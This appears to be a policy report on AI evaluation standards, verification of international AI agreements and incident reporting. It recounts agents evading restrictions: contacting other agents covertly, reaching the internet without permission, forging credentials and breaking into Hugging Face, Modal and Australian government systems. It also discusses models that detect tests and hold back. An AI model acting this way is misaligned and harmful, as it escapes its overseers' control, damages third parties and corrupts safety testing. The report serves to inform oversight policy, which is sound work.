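The NAAIMES guide is the closest thing to the common standard that Altman and Amodei requested, but it mainly covers capability tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out tests of AI agents, tests of how models tend to behave, attempts to break safeguards, and human uplift studies. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. So AISI could not have learned how to run Zero Energy from this first shared guide, nor could a government have learned what to do about the outcome. The guide refers people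 testing agents to other documents, including NIST's, and the network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

There is also disagreement over what to test. Most research has dealt with models, but people use systems in which a company has connected a model to tools, filters and its own data. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing these systems as well. A model that passes on its own might fail once a company connects it to email, so a certificate for the model alone could give false reassurance.

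### Who runs the tests now

AISI has some of the best access of any government tester. It examines frontier models before and after release, and for Zero Energy it tested an unreleased model with the cyber safeguards turned off. But the timing shows the arrangement's limits. AISI finished its runs on 13 November and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November, but the public didn't learn of AISI's result until two weeks later.

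The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models.

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and has since changed its name and focused on the science of testing. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Britain is coordinating it in 2026. It completed the guide at its latest meeting, in Seoul in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice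 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network has also run joint tests. In one, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a group of members that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The subject suited an international group, since few institutes have staff who can judge answers in many languages. The exercise also shows that governments can already run a common test when the subject isn't a military secret. But China, the main rival of the American companies, is not a member, so any standard the network adopted would have to reach it some other way.

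Companies do much of the testing. They have full access to their models and can test them during training, long before outsiders see them. They also have an interest in the result. To address that concern, Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their work with outside evaluators such as Irregular. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the state of the science and the independence of evaluators. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test future models has a reason to soften its criticism.

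Access to a model doesn't guarantee useful evidence about it, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator who gets a model for a few days, with its safeguards on and no record of its reasoning, may be unable to say anything useful about what the model could do without those safeguards. A common standard could set a minimum level of access, so that evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate it with each company.

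Testing can itself cause harm. OpenAI has described incidents during cyber tests of its models by outside evaluators. In one test, AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. In another, Irregular had meant to keep the models offline, but a configuration error let them reach the public internet. Realistic conditions make a test more informative but also more dangerous. The Zero Energy test had no internet access, which made it safer but less realistic. Any common standard for testing agents would need rules on containment as well as scoring.

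### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. NAAIMES warns that a model's behaviour can change when the input hints at an evaluation, and that such hints are unlikely in real use. Some models write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested, and testers can search for such remarks. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and researchers have no settled way to measure this.

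How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on the test. A model can't fake a break-in, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success would count even if it knew the network was a simulation. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model that recognised the test could have held back. Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret, since the model may have broken a rule because it thought nothing real was at stake. A clean record on a test of behaviour is the least trustworthy result, although it is the one a company would most like to show.

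The calculation with 300 runs assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the model can distinguish the two, even three million clean runs may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, report alongside the score any signs that the model detected the test, and keep monitoring the model after release. Monitoring is the strongest remedy because it covers the real use that tests are meant to imitate, but a failure after release may do real damage. A common standard could at least require every tester to report signs of detection, which NAAIMES already recommends, so that governments would know which clean results to distrust.

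### How quickly do tests go out of date?

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. No model had completed the institute's earlier, weakly defended range until April.

*Humanity's First Exam* became outdated almost as fast. Kelly and colleagues finished writing its questions in late July, choosing ones that leading models of the time had got wrong. By the time they published in November, the best models got nearly all of them right on a single try, and 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison had been released after the questions were finished. International standards usually take years to negotiate, so one that named a particular test would probably be obsolete before it took effect.

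Testers could standardise the procedure and keep replacing the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on the rebuilt version. Someone who didn't know the test had changed would think the model had got worse, so testers would have to run some older models on each new version to keep scores comparable.

An outdated test can still help decide when a safeguard is due. Once every leading model scores 100%, the test can no longer rank them or show how far their abilities exceed it. But if the safeguard is required as soon as a model can do the task at all, a perfect score still shows that the model has reached that threshold.

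### Can a shared test stay secret?

If a test's questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. This becomes more likely as more institutes and companies share the test, whether by accident or because a developer wants a better score. NAAIMES advises keeping questions or answers private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions to show what the exam was like and withheld the rest. Similarly, NIST has a new testing platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

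A second reason to keep tests on dangerous subjects secret is that a good set of questions about, say, biological weapons could help someone make one. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a compromise for the network, in which testers openly explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive data and any ways they found to get past safeguards.

Test questions withheld from the public can still reach the developer, because closed models run on their makers' computers and a tester normally has to send the questions there. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure computing environments. A double-blind test is meant to ensure that the developer doesn't see the questions and the tester doesn't get hold of the model. If this works at scale, it would remove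 much of the reason for companies and testers that don't trust each other to fear leaks.

Outsiders can't check a secret test for faulty questions. Of the 251 question families that enough volunteers could solve, Kelly and colleagues threw out 115 after an audit, for faults such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers in the marking key. A company that failed a secret test would have to take the tester's word that the questions were fair, and so would a government whose companies had failed a rival country's test.

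## How could countries check that AI agreements are kept?

Countries could check some promises about AI fairly well, mainly those about training very large models, which takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The ban on AI-developed biological weapons that Amodei proposed to the Security Council would be much harder to check, because somebody could break it with a finished model and a few chips.

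### What the ban would cover, and why rivals would want it checked

Published accounts of Amodei's speech give the subject of the ban but no wording. It could require governments not to use AI for biological weapons, or also to stop everyone else from doing so. Stanciuc reported that Amodei described the danger of bioterrorists using AI, which the second duty addresses more directly. A government could keep the first duty while a terrorist group misused a model made by one of its companies.

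In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be much worse.

Rivals need to check each other because a country that keeps a promise alone may end up worse off than if nobody had made it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same. Two governments may each work on a weapon in secret, even if both would prefer that it didn't exist, because each fears that the other is already working on it. Verification lets a government prove that it is keeping its promise. It can also deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as discovery is likely and comes early enough for others to respond.

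### Counting chips and data centres

Most proposals start with AI chips, which are physical objects that very few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and follow them to a data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this is more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

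Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. A chip's location could also be checked remotely by having a server at a known place send it a signal and time the reply. Signals travel at most about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is no more than 300 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem further away, but not closer. The weak point is that anyone who extracts the secret key identifying the chip can have another device answer instead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as new to export controls but possible with existing technology. Checking exported chips this way would also be a trial run for wider AI agreements.

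Counting a country's declared chips shows how much computing power it has declared, but not what the chips are doing or whether there are others. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

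### The computing power of a training run

Suppose an agreement sets rules for any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions). Suppose also that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, but achieves 40% of this in practice because it spends time waiting for data.

Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer would need 29 days with 100,000 chips, more than nine months with 10,000, and about eight years with 1,000.

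By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts. Satellites can reliably find sites above that size, because large cooling equipment stands out beside a fairly small building. Cooling equipment at smaller sites looks like that of a hotel or a hospital. The table applies these figures to the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, which would prohibit runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

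| Training run (operations) | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Approximate power | Could satellites find a single site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 megawatts | Almost certainly |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Yes, though a determined state might hide it |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Usually, if nobody is hiding it |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Probably not |

The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a developer could split a training run among twenty sites of 5,000 chips, each site drawing about 5 megawatts. As training methods improve, developers also need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its limit on training,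 towards runs that fit in sites too small for satellites to detect.

Inspectors could use compute accounting at data centres they already know about. The operator keeps a register of what the chips have done, and inspectors check whether enough chip time is missing from it for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would use only 8% of them, so inspectors who accounted for 90% of the site's work could not rule one out.

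Countries could check the register by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Devices on the cables could record the data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether the total work matches what was declared. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join the others in a large training run. These methods measure the size or kind of the work, and size is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting model will be.

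### Why misuse is harder to detect

Using a finished model takes very little computing power. For each word or part of a word it writes, a model does roughly two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million words or word parts, as much text as several long books. One chip at 40% utilisation could do that in 500 seconds. The training run in the example takes 500 million times as many operations. Real use is less efficient, but even if it took a hundred times as much computing, satellites and power meters would not detect it.

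A company can look for dangerous requests to a model that stays on its own computers, but not to an open model, which users run on their own machines. Users can also train away an open model's refusals, and no treaty can recall the copies. To monitor all use of the model, inspectors would have to know where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea is to keep a model's weights, its parameters after training, inside one secure data centre and watch the centre closely. This is impossible once a developer has published the weights.

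### Inspecting a model without giving it away

Inspectors could learn much more from access to the company and its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the results. He called this the key step in making commitments to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

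Evaluators inside a company could notice a project that a chip count would miss. Anthropic invited its evaluators in, but a rival government would want inspectors it had helped to choose, and the company would worry that those inspectors might steal the model.

One way is to test a model without revealing it to the tester, as Google DeepMind's double-blind trial is meant to do. The test can run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area on some chips that runs only code the company and the tester have both approved. They can also check that the files in the sealed area match those the company uses, so that it can't submit a safer model for the test.

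This would let a government learn, for instance, how well a rival's model answers questions about making pathogens. But Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even if the chips were perfectly secure, the score would apply only to the model the developer declared. It wouldn't show whether a military laboratory had another model, or how people used the tested one afterwards.

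### Protecting people who report violations

A secret training project needs engineers, and any of them might disclose it. Whistleblowers could also report things no instrument can measure, including how a laboratory plans to use a model. They are therefore among the few sources that could expose a state breaking Amodei's ban.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests encouraging whistleblowers with secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum that also covers their families. Its model for the rewards is an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but of uncertain effect, since much depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they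 are. A biological weapons project could be much smaller than a frontier AI company. If nobody comes forward, that is weak evidence that a country is complying, especially if it punishes informants harshly.

### Nuclear safeguards and the Biological Weapons Convention

Nuclear inspections are one precedent for checking AI agreements. Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors visit to check the quantities. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know what amount matters. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. After the programme came to light, the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity.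 Inspectors checking an AI agreement would face the same problem if a country hid data centres.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. Article I forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council under Article VI, but a permanent member can veto any action against itself. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought they would expose secrets without catching cheats.

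Biology is hard to inspect because the same microbes and equipment can be used for vaccine research or weapons, and a small stock can be grown into a large one. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an "AI verification system", as Fluegel (2025) recounts for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* criticized the announcement for lacking detail. The plan was to use AI to check on biology, so it would not check how AI itself is used, as Amodei's ban would require.

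The ban Amodei described resembles the Biological Weapons Convention much more than nuclear safeguards, because it forbids a purpose, while the means have many legitimate uses. It also adds little to what governments have already promised, since Article I of the convention covers biological weapons whether or not anyone uses AI to develop them.

The ban would add more if it set rules for models. For example, countries could agree that developers must test every frontier model for how much it helps people make biological weapons, and reduce any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Baker and colleagues give a similar rule as an example of what states could verify. Inspectors would then have something definite to check, as they do with plutonium. The rule would also fit Amodei's concern about terrorists, who are more likely to use a company's model than to train their own. It would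 still not cover open models already in circulation or any model a state kept secret.

### What is ready now, and what needs years

The simplest methods are the closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, provided governments let them in. Baker and colleagues found that whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work also need relatively little preparation.

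The more technical methods would reveal less of a company's secrets to inspectors, but they need more development. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years, but that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that, until that research made substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around both monitoring devices and security features built into chips.

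By 2026 engineers were building pilot verification systems. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is developing one on a rack of Nvidia chips, which records network traffic and repeats some of the computation. Amodo has a commercial interest in verification, and its one-rack pilot is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. The think tank IFP has advised the US government to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, which would at least give engineers a definite rule to design for.

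Restrictions on research would be harder to verify than limits on training. Scher lists 28 possible methods, from inspectors stationed in companies to AI programs that review code. But he cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new techniques behind two well-known models. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

### The case that it cannot work

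Some doubters think AI gives inspectors too little to measure. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union could tell types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear checks work because trained experts can confirm such measurements independently, and that there is no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. This is a strong objection to verifying what a model will do, but a much weaker one to verifying limits on training, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

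Inspections can also reveal too much. A government that lets inspectors see its best models and data centres may be showing a rival what to copy or attack. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) discuss this trade-off between transparency and security, and the difficulty of proving that something isn't happening, but they still think verification may be workable. Sealed tests would ease the trade-off if the chips were secure enough, but they wouldn't help prove that something isn't happening.

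Even if countries detect cheating, they might not be able to respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a complete pause in frontier development, which goes well beyond what Amodei asked for, between a leading country and one six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the later a country breaks the agreement, the faster it can advance. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but after two years it would need less than six. The shorter that time is, the more monitoring the leader needs to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

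In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The reasoning is more persuasive, and it implies that early work on cheaper verification is valuable even to governments that have not yet decided what to agree on.

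## How would faster incident reports work?

A company would first have to notice that its AI system had done something serious. It would then tell an authority within a fixed time and add details as it learned them, and the authority would warn anyone else at risk. A deadline would speed up only the reporting, and in the July break-in at Hugging Face, detection took longest. OpenAI's agents began the attack on 9 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to it until 20 July.

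Between them, Altman and Amodei asked for three kinds of message. Companies would report to an authority, governments would notify each other, and warnings about software flaws and threats would travel through Altman's secure channels.

OpenAI sent a warning of that last kind in early July, when it told the software company JFrog about a flaw its agents had exploited in a JFrog product. JFrog could start fixing the flaw without knowing what else the agents had done. Such warnings follow their own conventions. OpenAI's policy on flaws in other companies' software, for example, allows disclosure if the vendor agrees or there is credible evidence that someone is already exploiting the flaw.

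### The incidents behind the request

OpenAI's agents had been getting round their restrictions for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a training run first left other agents an unauthorised message on 12 May and reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI cleaned up the affected system and resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

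Over the next five days, the agents took about 17,600 actions. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's reconstruction, reported that most of these failed, but the rest gave the agents control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers, along with passwords, keys and a limited amount of private data. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

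Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, it told users that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that it had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, apparently without suspecting its own agents.

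OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, the company asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August. The Center on International Cooperation noted that the UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs also described the attack in a brief published as the General Assembly opened in September.

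In Australia, detection and reporting together took far longer, at twelve weeks. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got behind the public page of a government portal for statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

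Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public in New York on 23 September, the day Altman asked the Council for "accurate and speedy" reports. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company replied that it had notified officials after discovering the activity and had found no evidence of access to patient records (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). Published accounts do not give the date of the discovery, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting.

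There were other cases besides these and the four involving Claude that Anthropic reported. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public code library for the programming language Ruby.

In early September, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

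In the Hugging Face, Australian and wiki cases, the public heard first from somebody other than OpenAI. That is a good argument for compulsory reports, although it doesn't show that OpenAI meant to hide anything. OpenAI itself learned the truth about the Hugging Face case by accident, on 20 July.

### What counts as an AI incident?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, wrote the broadest official definition in wide use. It distinguishes an *AI incident*, in which an AI system has caused harm, from an *AI hazard*, in which a system could plausibly cause harm but has not. The OECD runs a public monitor that applies these labels to news stories, partly using AI.

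In July, for example, the monitor classified the reported deletion of users' files and databases by GPT-5.6 Sol as an incident because people had lost data (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). A year earlier, it had classified research on deceptive behaviour in tests as a hazard (OECD, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models*, 2025). By this standard, the break-in at Hugging Face was an incident, while the agents' first unauthorised internet access in May was at most a hazard.

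In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria include the kind of harm, its severity, who suffered it and what the AI system was doing. If countries used the same framework, they could add up and compare their cases. But the framework is voluntary and sets no deadline for companies to report incidents.

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, does create an obligation, but for a much narrower set of events. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines as any of the following:

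- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
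- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

New York and Illinois use the same definition in laws that take effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied it to the July break-in and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody was killed or injured, so only the deception clause could apply, and it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every means available to finish their task. The clause excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but this test was designed to measure hacking skills, so that condition was probably met. The clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which was the hardest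 condition to meet because the damage fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI published its account of the episode in August. That account makes deception easier to argue, because it describes agents that forged administrator credentials on the company's own systems. OpenAI also called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which a regulator could quote as evidence of increased risk. A company's lawyers could still dispute both the deception and the increased risk.

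Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that a developer may have to finish investigating an event before it knows whether the law requires a report, even though the report is meant to bring the facts to light. They would require a report when an event is likely to change what governments or the public know about the risks. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, because it revealed advanced abilities in a field such as biology or hacking, or because safety measures had failed, and the July break-in qualifies on all three grounds.

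Even a broad definition of harm would miss some worrying behaviour. The posts on the German wiki caused no security breach or measurable damage, but they showed that agents were writing to outside websites without the company's approval. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI said at the time it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced an internal process for staff to report safety issues. That process may matter more than the public reports, because what one team saw in May had not reached the people in charge by July.

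### How could authorities grade severity?

An authority can use a severity scale to decide which reports to read first and which to pass on. California's law classes events only as critical or not, with a shorter deadline if lives are in immediate danger. The EU's code of practice sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm.

Nuclear regulators have a more developed tool, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990. It has seven levels, each for events about ten times as severe as those on the level below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are the only events rated at level 7.

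The nuclear scale covers harm to people and the environment, damage to a plant's barriers, and failures of safety systems that hurt nobody. A similar AI scale could grade the harm done, how far people lost control of the system, and which safeguards failed. The July break-in would rank fairly low for harm and higher for the other two. The scale would also have covered what OpenAI discovered in late May, a failure of safeguards without known harm.

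AI incidents, however, have no unit of measurement comparable to a dose of radiation, and the number of actions an agent takes is a poor guide to severity. The agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face and left about 17,000 posts on the wiki, but the first case was a serious intrusion into a company's systems and the second was closer to a nuisance. Officials would have to grade AI incidents by judgement, at least at first, and two countries could easily grade the same incident differently.

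### Who would have had to report the July break-in, and by when?

The table applies the existing rules to the July case. It counts from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. New York's law was not yet in force, so its row is hypothetical.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Was a report due? | Last day, if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Arguably not | 4 August |
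| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours | Arguably not, because the definition is the same | 23 July |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Probably, with some doubt about unreleased models | 25 July |

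The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets specific deadlines, counted in days from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Besides the deadlines in the table, it allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI has signed the code in full. OpenAI has also published a governance framework that covers incident response under both the code and California's law.

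The EU's reporting duties may not have applied to the July incident, because they cover models that a company puts on the European market, and an internal research model did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset, so a cautious company would have filed a report.

OpenAI published its statement on 21 July, before all three deadlines, so none of them would have brought the news out sooner. They could, however, have changed what OpenAI reported and to whom. OpenAI chose what to put in its public statement, whereas an authority that receives a report can ask questions if the law allows it.

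California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list other things a government would want to know, including how the company detected the problem, how long that took, how difficult it was to stop the agents, whether there were earlier signs, and when the company intends to restart the model. They argue that authorities need powers to investigate because nobody can predict every relevant question before an incident.

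When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A California Assembly analysis of the bill described the limit as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from its discovery. In the Australian case, counting from the incident would have set a deadline of 3 July. If the count starts at discovery, a company that takes eleven weeks to notice a breach still has another 15 days to report it. This is fair, since nobody can report what they don't know, but it gives the most time to the company with the weakest monitoring. A reporting law therefore needs a companion rule requiring developers to monitor what their agents do.

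The reporting period might have started earlier, on 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident about its own infrastructure. If a rule had treated that incident as a serious breach, a five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day the agents found the credentials they used against Hugging Face. An official probably would not have read the report and stopped the tests within hours. But having to write the report might have led somebody at OpenAI to ask what the agents had been doing since May.

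### Should a company report before it knows what happened?

Altman asked for reports that are both accurate and speedy, but these aims conflict. By 24 July, executives at other AI companies were publicly demanding details of the break-in. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete but gave no date (Fortune, 2026), and the report came out a month later.

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July shows that an incomplete report can be useful. The company had not yet identified the model behind the attack or finished checking whether customers' data was affected. But it could tell users to replace their access tokens, which was sound advice whoever the attacker was.

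Most reporting systems ask for a short notice first and a full report later. Arnold and Llerena recommend this when writing a detailed report would take people away from stopping the damage. California's law lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which should make companies less afraid of making a mistake in an early report.

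Officials also have to be willing to revise their statements. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to level 5 within a week and to level 7 after a month. Many people took the changes as a sign that the government had played down the danger, but waiting a month to give an accurate rating would have been worse for people living near the plant.

A premature report is most dangerous when it names the wrong culprit. On 16 July Hugging Face couldn't say whether the attacker had used a commercial model or an openly available one, or who was behind the attack. If the target had been a defence ministry, officials might have suspected a hostile state. First notices should therefore describe what happened and what the victim can do about it, and leave blame for later.

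### Secrecy and the fear of punishment

Incident reports can contain trade secrets, personal data and descriptions of unrepaired flaws, and California exempts them from its public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, it must publish a yearly summary that combines the cases and removes the names. So few companies build frontier models that the summary will have to be vague to keep readers from guessing which company each incident involved.

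Too much secrecy defeats the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena warn that if information stays inside a state agency with little authority, companies will have spent effort reporting it and almost nothing will come of it. They want it to reach people who can act on it, who are usually in the federal government when national security is involved. European officials could also share some of what they receive with countries outside the EU, because the AI Act allows confidentiality agreements with them.

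Public discussion also helps. In July, academics, amateurs and people at OpenAI's competitors asked many of the questions that investigators later had to answer. A reasonable approach would be to give the authority the full report, give possible victims what they need to protect themselves, and publish the rest once engineers have fixed the flaws.

*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies define in advance which events count as incidents. When one happens, they would promptly notify a government agency, which would take steps to contain it. The companies would then improve their defences, so that the agency doesn't just collect reports of the same failure. The proposal follows American practice in civil aviation, nuclear power and high-risk biological research.

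Fear of punishment can deter companies from reporting incidents more than the wish to protect trade secrets does. OpenAI itself supplied the information that prompted Australia's inquiry, which will examine whether prosecutors could bring criminal charges against the company. That could discourage other companies from reporting. American aviation has addressed this problem since the 1970s through a confidential programme run by NASA. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

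A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for a failure that a company reports promptly and make concealment a separate offence. But a rich company might treat reporting as an easy way to escape the consequences, so the rule should leave victims free to sue and deny the reduced penalty to companies that had ignored earlier warnings. It is debatable whether OpenAI would have qualified for the reduction in July, given what its staff had seen in May.

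### What nuclear accidents and epidemics teach about warning other countries

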